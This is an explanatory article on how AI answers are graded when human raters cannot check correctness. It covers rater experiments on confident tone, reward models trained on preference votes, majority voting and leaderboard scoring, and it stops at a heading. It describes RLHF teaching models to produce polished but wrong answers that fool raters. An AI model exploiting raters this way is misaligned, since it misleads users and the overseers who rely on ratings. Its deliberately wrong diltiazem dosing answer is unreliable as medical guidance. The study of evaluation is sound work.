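# Grading AI outputs with models when human raters cannot judge correctness

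## What it means to grade an answer you cannot check

Developers of AI language models need to know how good their models' answers are, and most kinds of answer have to be read and judged individually. Paid raters and members of the public do much of this grading, and other models do a growing share. Many of the questions now come from medicine, law, engineering and finance, where most readers lack the training to tell a correct answer from one that is only well written.

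Suppose two models are asked how a doctor should treat a patient who arrives at hospital with atrial fibrillation, a fast and irregular heart rhythm that starts in the upper chambers. The patient has stable blood pressure and Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, in which an extra strip of conducting tissue joins the upper and lower chambers of the heart. One model gives a two-line answer that recommends procainamide, ibutilide or a controlled electric shock (cardioversion), and advises against diltiazem. The other model gives a full-page answer that explains atrial fibrillation under clear headings, recommends diltiazem with a first dose of 0.25 milligrams per kilogram and an infusion of 5 to 15 milligrams an hour, and lists the vital signs to watch.

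The second answer could kill the patient. Diltiazem slows conduction through the atrioventricular node, the normal electrical path between the upper and lower chambers. The extra tissue bypasses the node, so rapid impulses can still reach the lower chambers and cause a fatal rhythm. Aphivantrakul, Sheffield and Agrawal (2026), in *Left Ventricular Hypertrophy with Ventricular Pre-Excitation*, cite the 2023 US guideline in support of the treatments in the short answer and against diltiazem. Ngarmukos, Methavigul and colleagues (2025), in *2025 Thai guideline for the diagnosis and management of atrial fibrillation*, also tell doctors to avoid diltiazem in these patients.

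A careful reader without training in cardiology could look up the long answer and be reassured. *Treatment of supraventricular arrhythmias in critical care patients with sepsis* reports that the 2024 European guideline lists diltiazem among the first-choice drugs for slowing atrial fibrillation when the heart still pumps adequately. *Diltiazem Dosing Strategies in the Management of Atrial Fibrillation* reports that many emergency physicians prefer it and gives the same doses. All of this holds for ordinary atrial fibrillation, but the reader would have to know that the syndrome changes the treatment.

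An answer is correct if a qualified person with enough time would find that it is right and does what the user asked. Presentation covers the features that can change without affecting correctness, such as fluency, length, formatting and a confident tone. Suppose someone swaps the drugs in the example, so that the polished page recommends procainamide and the two-line reply recommends diltiazem. The swap reverses which answer is correct but leaves their presentation unchanged, so a rater who picks the page both times is rating presentation.

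A rater who likes one answer better than another is not mistaken about their own preference, even if the answer they like is wrong. But if they judge that answer to be correct, an expert can show that the judgment is false, as a cardiologist could for a question about heart disease. Preference ratings are therefore misleading when someone treats them as judgments of correctness.

Presentation has value of its own. In *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), expert graders often weigh structure, style and format as well as correctness. A client may reasonably send back an accurate report that is very hard to read. A single rating is a problem because it mixes presentation and correctness in unknown proportions.

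Paid raters do get questions like the one about the heart patient. In December 2024, Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* described a rule change for contractors who rate answers from Google's Gemini models. The earlier rules let them skip questions such as a niche one about cardiology, but the new rules reportedly did not. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, contractors now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that the subject was outside their field. A layperson rating the answer about the heart patient would mostly be judging its presentation.

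### Where the ratings go

Ratings have three main uses. The first is to score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Fortune (2026) describes another benchmark, the AI Productivity Index, from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to work for AI developers. It covers medicine, law, management consulting and investment banking. The second use is to rank models on public leaderboards, where anyone who chooses to take part can vote. On Chatbot Arena, one of the subjects of *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The third use is as training data to change how a model answers.

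A grading error on a benchmark or leaderboard produces a misleading score that a better measurement can later replace, but a grading error in training data shapes the model. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a given rating is used for measurement or training. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that when raters complained about work on subjects such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer, Google replied that ratings help it measure its systems and do not directly affect its models.

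### Who grades, and at what cost

A program can grade some answers, for example by running code against its tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such checks as fast, cheap and reproducible, but liable to reject valid answers in a form the check doesn't cover. Domain experts, non-expert raters or model graders have to grade the rest.

A domain expert is trained in the subject of the answer and can check it, but expert time is expensive. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a September 2026 report in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, puts average pay on Mercor at $111 an hour, with doctors offered $110 to $250. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports a rate of up to $400 for a civil rights attorney. Each expert comparison in the open part of GDPval took more than an hour on average, and OpenAI collected nine for every model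 on each of 220 tasks. At $111 an hour, those 1,980 comparisons would cost at least $220,000 per model. Experts can also check answers only in their own field, so a cardiologist who grades a tax memo is a non-expert rater.

Non-expert raters cost much less than experts. The Nation (2025) reports starting pay of $16 an hour for generalists who rate Google's AI, and $20 or more for "super raters", who do the same kind of work but usually hold a master's or doctoral degree. A doctorate in an unrelated field such as history does little to help a rater judge an answer about the drug diltiazem. These raters can tell whether an answer keeps to a word limit, contradicts itself or reads easily. Experiments have tested how well they can judge correctness beyond that.

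A model grader, often called an LLM judge or an autograder, is a language model that scores or compares outputs. Patwardhan and colleagues describe theirs as faster and cheaper than experts but not a full substitute for them. A model grader has learned from a great deal of text, including medical guidelines, so it may well catch the diltiazem error that a paid generalist would miss. It may also have the same knowledge gap as the model that wrote the answer. Anthropic lists two further weaknesses: verdicts can vary between runs, and the grader needs calibration against people.

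Automated grading is cheap enough to use on many questions, and Anthropic's developer documentation recommends this over grading a few by hand, even though the signal is slightly weaker. This is reasonable as long as the grader's errors vary in direction, because they then tend to cancel out. If the grader consistently scores polished answers too high, adding more questions won't reduce that error.

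A score is hard to interpret without knowing who or what gave it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers should report how many graders they used, the graders' qualifications and how well the graders agreed. If they used a model as a grader, they should also report whether they compared it with human graders and what they found.

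### Grading formats

In single-answer scoring, the grader sees a question and one answer, and gives a mark, such as a number from 1 to 10 or a pass or fail. In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same question and chooses the better one, or sometimes declares a tie. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) writes these as J(a) and J(a, b), where J is the judge and a and b are answers. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of model graders, reports that pairwise comparison is the most common format both for comparing models and for producing training feedback.

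A grader that compares two answers does not have to decide what a score of 7 means, but comparison has two drawbacks. The number of pairs grows quickly, since n answers make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten answers. The more serious drawback is that one answer wins even when both are bad, such as when both recommend diltiazem.

Single scores have a different weakness. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model grader gives one number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. A grader that misses the error about diltiazem would probably score the long answer much higher. Even a grader with some doubts about the drug might do so, because clarity and apparent helpfulness can offset those doubts in the combined score.

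Either kind of grader can use a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for each score. For the heart patient, a cardiologist might write that an answer passes if it names procainamide, ibutilide or cardioversion, but fails if it recommends diltiazem, verapamil, a beta-blocker or adenosine, whatever else it contains. Anyone who can recognize these names can then grade the two answers correctly.

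A reference answer serves a similar purpose. The grader compares the answer under test with a known good one, and the score becomes J(a, r), where r is the reference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends this for factual tasks on which the grader may lack reliable knowledge, and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) adds that it discourages a preference for long or irrelevant material. With both devices, the expert writes once per question instead of reading every answer, and any number of cheaper graders can use the result. Companies now hire experts to do this writing. A Mercor listing, for example, asks management consultants to write up a case from their own practice and the reference answer for grading a model's attempt.

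However, the expert has to foresee what answers will look like. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test marked the solution as a failure, although it was better for the customer than the expected one. Criteria can also be too vague. A rubric that says only "medically accurate" leaves the non-expert rater to decide what is accurate, which the rubric should have settled. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two domain experts, working independently, should reach the same pass or fail verdict on a task.

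### Right and wrong answers, passed and failed

When a grader marks each answer pass or fail, every answer has four possible results. Suppose a domain expert has checked 100 answers and found 60 right and 40 wrong, and a cheaper grader then marks the same 100. The expert's verdicts, or expert labels, are the standard.

| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 54 | 6 | 60 |
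| **Wrong answer** | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The true acceptance rate is the share of right answers that the grader passes, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes, here 16 of 40, or 40%. Each rate comes from a single row, so neither depends on how many right answers the model produced.

The true acceptance rate and the false acceptance rate mean little separately. A grader who passes every answer scores 100% on both. When the two rates are equal, a pass gives no information about whether the answer is correct, even if the grader and the expert often agree. Measures of agreement beyond chance are designed to detect this.

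The grader in the example also distorts benchmark scores. The model was right 60% of the time but scores 70%. If a weaker model gets 20 of 100 answers right, the same grader passes 18 of those and 32 of the 80 wrong ones, for a score of 50%. The grader therefore shrinks a 40-point difference in accuracy to a 20-point difference in score.

For pairwise comparison, the nearest equivalent is to count how often the grader picks the right answer in pairs where exactly one is right.

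The false acceptance rate also depends on which wrong answers go into the bottom row. A rater may reject nearly every wrong answer that is garbled or off topic but accept nearly every one that looks like the page on diltiazem, so a rate measured on clumsy errors is of little use for predicting the rate on polished ones.

### From preferences to a trained model

Preference data are records of which answer a rater preferred. A developer uses them to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score. In the usual method, training adjusts the reward model so that the answer the rater chose gets the higher score. If answers A and B receive scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores give 50%, and a 2-point lead for A gives about 88%. The developer then trains a second model, which people will use,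 to write answers that earn high scores from the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Correctness affects this procedure only through the raters' choices. The reward model can learn to favor right answers when raters can check them. If raters can't check and choose the better-looking page, the reward model learns to reward good-looking pages, and the second model learns to write them, whether they name the right drug or the wrong one. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on the people who do this work, reports a similar result in which chatbots trained on ratings became good at sounding clever but stayed too unreliable for much practical use. Software was the exception, because a program can test code automatically. AI companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for fields that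 have no such test.

### Longer tasks

When a model's answer was a paragraph, an expert could check it in minutes, but models now produce much larger pieces of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

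The tasks behind METR's time horizons were mostly software tasks whose success a program can check, so the trend describes the kind of work that is easiest to grade. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people in ordinary workplaces may disagree about whether someone did a finished task well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. METR's newer tests include open-ended work, and METR's own researchers had to score one of them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

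Part of the problem is that checking takes time. GDPval tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and a comparison takes a little over one. If that proportion held for a 40-hour task, a single comparison would take about six hours and cost more than $600 at Mercor's average rate. A grader with less time has to sample, and checking five of fifty steps at random will find a single fatal error only one time in ten. The definition of correctness requires a qualified person with enough time, and an expert in a hurry meets only the first condition.

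Errors also become harder to see as models improve. Weak models often wrote muddled sentences or answered a different question, and a non-expert rater could reject those answers. Better models make fewer of these mistakes, so a larger share of their wrong answers are wrong in the way the diltiazem page is. A rater's false acceptance rate can therefore rise even if their skill stays the same.

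## Finding out what human raters can judge

Before relying on human ratings, a developer can measure how often its raters mark wrong answers as correct and how much the answers' wording affects this. The test starts with a few dozen answers that domain experts have already labeled right or wrong.

An editor writes each wrong answer in two versions. The plain version states the answer without comment. The self-assured version adds phrases such as "clearly" and "without doubt" but keeps every fact, number and recommendation and stays close to the same length. An expert confirms that both versions contain the same error. The developer mixes the wrong answers with right ones and randomly assigns each rater only one version of any answer. The rater marks each answer correct or incorrect.

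As an invented example, suppose 40 wrong answers each have a plain version and a self-assured version, and one rater marks each version. The raters accept 12 of the plain versions and 20 of the self-assured ones, so the false acceptance rates are 30% and 50%. These raters therefore miss 30% of the errors even when the tone is plain. The 20-point difference is the effect of tone, unless it arose by chance.

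How often chance alone would produce a difference this large depends on which answers the raters accepted in each version. Suppose they accepted 10 answers in both versions, 2 more only in the plain version and 10 more only in the self-assured one. If tone made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. If they instead accepted no answer in both versions, the split would be 20 to 12, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The false acceptance rates are the same in both cases, so the developer needs to keep the verdict on every answer as well as the totals.

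The right answers should be rewritten in the same way. Suppose raters accept 26 of 40 right answers (65%) in the plain version and 34 (85%) in the self-assured one. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is then 35 points in either tone. The self-assured tone has made raters more lenient but no worse at telling right from wrong, so it mainly distorts comparisons between a self-assured model and a plain one. If raters had still accepted only 65% of the right answers in the self-assured tone, the gap would have shrunk to 15 points. Ratings of self-assured answers would then carry much less information about correctness, even if every model wrote that way.

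The wrong answers should resemble mistakes that models really make. If the developer has too few of those, it can plant errors in real answers. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepFact* with sentences from AI-written research reports. They listed typical failures from a pilot study, such as a misattributed citation, reversed cause and effect, or a general claim missing its qualifier, and edited sentences to match. Planting an error is quick because the editor only has to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong, whereas checking an untouched sentence can take hours. The planted errors and some claims known to be true made up a quarter of what the raters saw, and the raters knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

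### The 2023 experiment on tone

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment on the effect of tone. The models used are now obsolete, but the raters were ordinary crowdworkers, whose reading habits have probably changed much less.

The first part of the study examined what an overall score measures. Four models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and the researchers added human-written reference answers, bringing the total to 900 texts. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, inconsistency with the request, irrelevance, repetition and refusal to answer. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score.

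Six of the ten error types lowered a text's score. Refusals had the largest effect, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller ones. The four types with no measured effect included harmful content and bad grammar, but these appeared in under 1% of texts, so the study could hardly have detected their influence. A text could therefore contain a factual error and still score well. However, the regression used only errors that crowdworkers had noticed, and they may have missed many others.

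The second part tested for such misses. The researchers changed the models' tone by instructing them to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, or to use complex language. A baseline had no added instruction. The raters saw only the 1,500 resulting answers. As a standard for comparison, the three authors labeled 300 examples for each error type. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the main results exclude refusals.

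| Hidden instruction | Factual error rate, crowdworkers | Factual error rate, authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors as the tone of the answers grew more assertive, while the authors found more. The data do not show which errors the crowdworkers missed, because the rates are overall figures and the authors labeled only part of the material. As a rough upper limit, even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught about a fifth of the errors in the baseline answers and fewer than one in ten in the assertive answers. In the cautious answers, they may have caught more than half.

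Complex language did not have this effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at similar rates in simple answers (5.1%) and complex answers (4.4%), although the authors found fewer errors in the complex ones.

The main weakness is that the "experts" were the authors, Hosking and colleagues, who knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. They also labeled only 300 examples. If these were divided evenly among the five kinds of instruction, each of the authors' figures is based on about 60 answers, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The crowdworkers' figures are based on more answers, so their fall from 4.3% to 2.2% is stronger evidence than the rise in the authors' figures.

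The hidden instructions also changed the content of the answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims, so fewer things in them could be wrong. The paired-wording test avoids this problem by keeping the claims fixed.

Perceived quality also rose with assertiveness. Their correlation was 0.68, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, compared with 0.53 between quality and complexity. Raters may reward an assertive tone, or they may perceive good answers as assertive. The hidden instructions give some support to the first explanation, since instructions to be assertive slightly raised quality scores and instructions to be cautious produced the lowest. But cautious answers may deserve lower scores if they say less.

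### Why raters miss errors

The simplest explanation is that checking facts takes longer than reading. Hosking and colleagues told raters to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They paid £0.60 to check a pair of answers, and median pay across the study was more than £13 an hour. At that rate, raters spent less than three minutes checking both answers for seven kinds of error and scoring them, which is too little time to look up many facts. Refusals are obvious at a glance, and raters agreed about them much more often. Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors.

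A second explanation is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments about particular qualities. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to 1977 work by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson and applies it to the rating of AI answers. A rater who finds an answer fluent and pleasant may score it highly for accuracy without checking it.

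The 2023 study also found this effect in the other direction. As an attention check, it sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different request. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. They also reported more factual errors in it, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Answering the wrong request doesn't make an answer less accurate, but raters seem to have decided that the answer was bad and then marked it down in every respect.

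The third explanation is that people are more likely to judge a statement true when they can process it easily. Elangovan and colleagues cite experiments by Reber and Schwarz (1999) and others as evidence. Clear presentation, repetition, or a familiar accent can make a statement easier to process. This shortcut is tolerable among people, since someone who knows a subject well can often explain it smoothly. But a language model can write just as smoothly when it recommends a treatment that would kill the patient. Domain experts interviewed for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) also worried that false but plausible statements would mislead non-experts.

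These effects can easily distort ratings, because rating scales record how accurate an answer seems to the rater. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 used such scales to judge whether AI answers were factually correct and complete. They warn that researchers may wrongly conclude from such ratings that a model performs as well as a doctor.

Under all three explanations, raters could find the error if they looked properly. If so, more pay or smaller questions might help, but raters who lack the knowledge to recognize an error need a different remedy.

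### Later tests of tone and length

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, held the content of explanations fixed and varied the tone, as in the paired-wording test. They showed 800 people one explanation each, in which a model reasoned about whether the behavior in an image and a short text was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, and others had a planted error (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail). The researchers then changed the tone by swapping individual words, using "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version, "likely" in the neutral one and "definitely" in the confident one.

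The confident tone made people less likely to report an error. It multiplied the odds of reporting one by an estimated factor of about 0.6, so a person with a 50% chance of reporting an error under a neutral tone would have about a 38% chance under the confident one. The tone barely changed people's trust in the model or their agreement with its verdict, so a developer who only asked raters how much they trusted each answer would have missed the effect.

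The type of error mattered more than the tone. People reported a problem in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% with an invented detail, but only 39% with a missing step. They also reported a problem in 15.5% of sound explanations. The error in the polished page on diltiazem is also an omission, since the page ignores the patient's syndrome. A paired-wording test that contained only contradictions would overestimate how well raters find errors.

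This experiment measures attention more than knowledge, because the scenarios were moral and participants had everything they needed to find the error. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used factual questions that most of their 301 participants could not have answered alone. The questions came from academic and professional subjects and from trivia. Participants read an answer and explanation from an older model (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o) and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

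The researchers measured how often a participant was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60 when they read the models' usual explanations. The models' own probabilities for their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations did not convey it.

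A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words, while the shortest kind gave only the answer and the model's level of certainty. Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest. Tone had the same effect in the first version of the invented example.

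Participants did not improve on the model when they overruled it. After rating each multiple-choice answer, they chose their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A non-expert rater's disagreement with a model is therefore weak evidence that the model is wrong.

### What non-experts can find on the web

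Raters can look things up, and the guideline that warns against diltiazem is on the web. Rein and colleagues tested how well people answer hard questions with the help of searching in GPQA, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry published in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field tried to answer them, as did skilled people from other fields who could use the web. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the experts got 65% right and the non-experts 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

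The non-experts were offered bonuses for right answers and spent more than 35 minutes on the average question, so lack of effort does not explain the result. It is harder to interpret why the experts fell short of a perfect score, because some of the original questions were faulty or ambiguous. Choosing among four options differs from grading one answer, but someone who cannot pick the right option after half an hour of searching is also unlikely to notice when a confident explanation supports a wrong answer.

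GPQA's question writers designed the questions to be hard to answer with a web search, so they show the hard end of what raters can check. At the easy end, a rater can look up the year of a treaty or the population of a city in a minute. The diltiazem error falls in between, because a rater who thinks to search for the drug and the syndrome together can easily find the warning.

Models now do much better than the people who took part. Artificial Analysis lists a score of 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions. When a non-expert and a model of this strength disagree about such a question, the non-expert is usually wrong.

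### Why more raters do not fix shared errors

A common response to unreliable raters is to hire more of them and take a majority vote. This works when their mistakes are independent. If each of 11 raters has a 30% chance of accepting a certain wrong answer, a majority will accept it only about 8% of the time. But if the answer is so persuasive that each rater has a 60% chance of accepting it, a majority will accept it about 75% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. Public leaderboards have the same weakness, even with thousands of votes.

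An average false acceptance rate of 30% could come from independent mistakes or shared ones. Each rater might have a separate 30% chance of missing each error, or all raters might miss the same 30% of errors. Voting nearly eliminates independent mistakes but doesn't reduce shared ones. To find out which kind the raters are making, the developer can give every test answer to several raters. If nearly all of them wrongly accept the same answers, the mistakes are shared. High agreement between raters doesn't rule this out because, as Huang and colleagues point out, it cannot reveal shared blind spots.

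Majority voting can discard errors that a rater found. In the first part of the 2023 study, each text received four sets of marks, and the most common mark counted. If each rater has a 30% chance of noticing an error, at least one of four will notice it 76% of the time, but three or more will notice it only 8% of the time. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports that individual annotators of medical answers were likely to miss factual errors that an adjudicator later confirmed.

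An objection doesn't always mean that the answer is wrong, though. In the experiment on moral reasoning, raters wrongly objected to 15.5% of sound answers. If four raters each object at that rate, about half of all sound answers will draw at least one objection, so the objections need to go to someone who can settle them.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied whether to divide a fixed number of ratings among many items with few raters each or few items with many raters each. They built a simulator and fitted it to real ratings, mostly of whether comments were toxic, chatbot conversations safe or texts offensive. The simulator generated human ratings and the outputs of two models, one that followed the human pattern and one that deviated from it. The researchers then looked for the combination of items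 and raters per item that needed the fewest total ratings to show reliably which model was closer to the human ratings.

The result depended on how they measured closeness. When they compared the full spread of opinion, more than ten raters per item was usually best. On the toxicity data, for instance, 1,000 ratings in total were enough, with 120 raters on each item. When they compared only the majority verdicts, the same data required 2,500 ratings, and one rater per item worked best. Two of the researchers, Korn and Welty, therefore advise in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) adding items rather than raters to match a majority vote. They also warn that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few to capture disagreement.

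Later work suggests that raters' individual habits increase the best number of raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tracked how the same rater behaved across items. In one comparison on chatbot safety ratings, tracking this raised the number from 40 to 100.

These figures don't apply to questions of correctness. The simulator uses human opinion as the standard, so the raters cannot all be wrong. That is reasonable for offensiveness, which depends partly on what people find offensive. But diltiazem is unsafe for this patient even if a hundred people think it is safe, and asking that many people only measures their mistaken belief more precisely.

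### What helps

The easiest improvement is to ask raters a narrower question. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into atomic facts, single claims that a rater can check one at a time, so that the rater's general impression of the answer has less influence. For example, a non-expert may well be able to say whether a particular guideline tells doctors to avoid diltiazem in patients with this syndrome. As with a rubric, an expert still has to choose the question.

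Instructions can also be narrower. Elangovan and colleagues describe a procedure in which raters first pick out ambiguous cases, and the organizers add decisions on a few of these to the guidelines before the real rating begins. Even a list of errors can change what raters attend to. In the 2023 study, overall scores from people who had also checked the answers for errors tracked those errors more closely than scores from people who had never seen the list.

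A developer can also remove differences in tone before rating by having an editor rewrite every answer in the same plain style. When Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though their own answers to the questions did not improve. This approach depends on the model's internal probability being a fair guide to when its answers are wrong.

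Qualified raters help within their field, but credentials are not enough. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists, each with a first-author paper in the area, to check claims in AI-written research reports. The specialists scored only 60.8% on hidden claims with known answers, four in five of which were unsupported. If any verdict other than "supported" counts as catching the problem, they accepted between 24% and 49% of the unsupported claims. The paired-wording test starts with expert labels, which need checking for the same reason.

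The specialists did far better when they had evidence to assess. In the second stage, an AI agent checked each claim. When it disagreed with the recorded label, it submitted its own verdict with reasons and sources. The specialist compared these with the existing reasons and kept the stronger case. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. Some of this gain must come from the agents, since a specialist who simply accepted a good agent's proposals would also have improved.

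Models can help find errors that people missed. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) used a model to list possible inconsistencies in summaries, with instructions to list too many rather than too few. The researchers then reviewed the list themselves and found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that were labeled consistent in an earlier dataset.

Raters may approve whatever the model suggests. Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025* describes a study in which translation raters produced better ratings when they started from existing error marks. The researchers had inserted some false marks. Most raters deleted them, but a minority kept around 80% of them. A developer who gives raters suggestions should include a few false ones and stop using the raters who keep them.

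Extra time helps most when raters know what to look for. A cardiologist with ten minutes and the guideline can settle the question about diltiazem, while GPQA's non-experts gained little from spending half an hour on a hard question. The paired-wording test can show which kind of help a group of raters needs. If they accept few wrong answers that are plainly worded but many that are confidently worded, a uniform style and narrower questions may be enough. If they accept many of both even with time and sources, the developer needs experts in that subject.

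## Reading preference votes and leaderboards

A developer can test the raters it hires, but a public leaderboard takes votes from anyone. Voters choose their own questions, nobody asks what they are trained in, and no expert checks their votes. How the site turns votes into scores partly determines what the ranking measures.

### From votes to a ranking

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena, asks visitors to compare answers from two unnamed models. Visitors can pick the better answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad, and they see the models' names only after voting. The site collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its first nine months (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*).

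Ranking models by their share of wins would favor any model that happened to meet weak opponents. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a strength, s, and turns two strengths into a probability of winning with the same formula that turns a reward model's scores into a predicted preference. The formula is simpler when written as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

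log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and the log-odds are 0.405. If B also beats C 60% of the time, the two log-odds add up to 0.81, so A should beat C about 69% of the time, even if voters never compare A and C directly. That prediction assumes one number can describe each model's strength against every opponent.

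Leaderboards usually multiply the strengths by about 174, so that a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning and a 70-point lead means a 60% win rate. Only the differences between scores matter. Adding 100 points to every model's score would change no prediction, so the scores can't show how good any answer is.

Each score also has a confidence interval, the range of values that fit the votes reasonably well. Chiang and colleagues rank a model below another only when the two intervals don't overlap, so several models can share a rank.

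### How the votes compare with expert verdicts

Chiang and colleagues also checked the votes by having experts rejudge 160 randomly chosen comparisons. One set compared GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-2-13B, and another compared it with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students who did not know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per comparison.

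| Share of battles with the same verdict | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Visitors and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Visitors agreed with experts about 73 to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other about 79 to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. They think the experts disagreed mainly over questions that have no single right answer.

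Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because GPT-4-Turbo won most battles whoever judged them. Against Llama-2-13B, visitors preferred it 81.2% of the time and the first expert 89.4%. If both had picked winners at random at those rates, they would have agreed about 75% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106), slightly more than they did. The second expert agreed with visitors 78% of the time, compared with 73% expected by chance. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo set, agreement was more clearly above chance, at 74% and 83% for the two experts compared with an expected 67% and 71%. The calculation ignores ties, so it is only a rough check, but it suggests that a single vote is weak evidence of which answer an expert would prefer.

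Many votes together did identify the stronger model but understated its lead. The visitors' votes put GPT-4-Turbo about 250 points ahead of Llama-2-13B, while the experts' verdicts imply 330 to 370. Mistakes that affect both models equally shrink a lead without changing the order.

The check has two limits. Graduate students with a search engine are not experts in everything visitors ask about, so they may have missed some of the same errors the visitors missed. Also, GPT-4-Turbo was far better than its opponents, whereas the models competing for the top of a leaderboard are so close that a small bias toward one style of answer can reverse their order.

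### Adding presentation to the formula

The Bradley-Terry model can include presentation as an extra term:

log-odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + w × (x_A − x_B)

Here x is the amount of some feature in each answer, such as bold text, and w is the weight that voters appear to give it. Suppose A wins 60% of its battles against B, which is log-odds of 0.405, and its heavier formatting accounts for 0.3 of that. With the remaining 0.105, A would win about 53% of the time if both models formatted their answers alike, and its lead would fall from 70 points to 18.

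We can estimate w from the votes because a model does not format every answer in the same way. If A wins 60% of battles in which its answer has one unit more bold text than B's, but 53% when the two have equal amounts, w is about 0.3. The fit makes this comparison across all pairs of models at once. With several features, each gets its own weight.

### Which features predict votes

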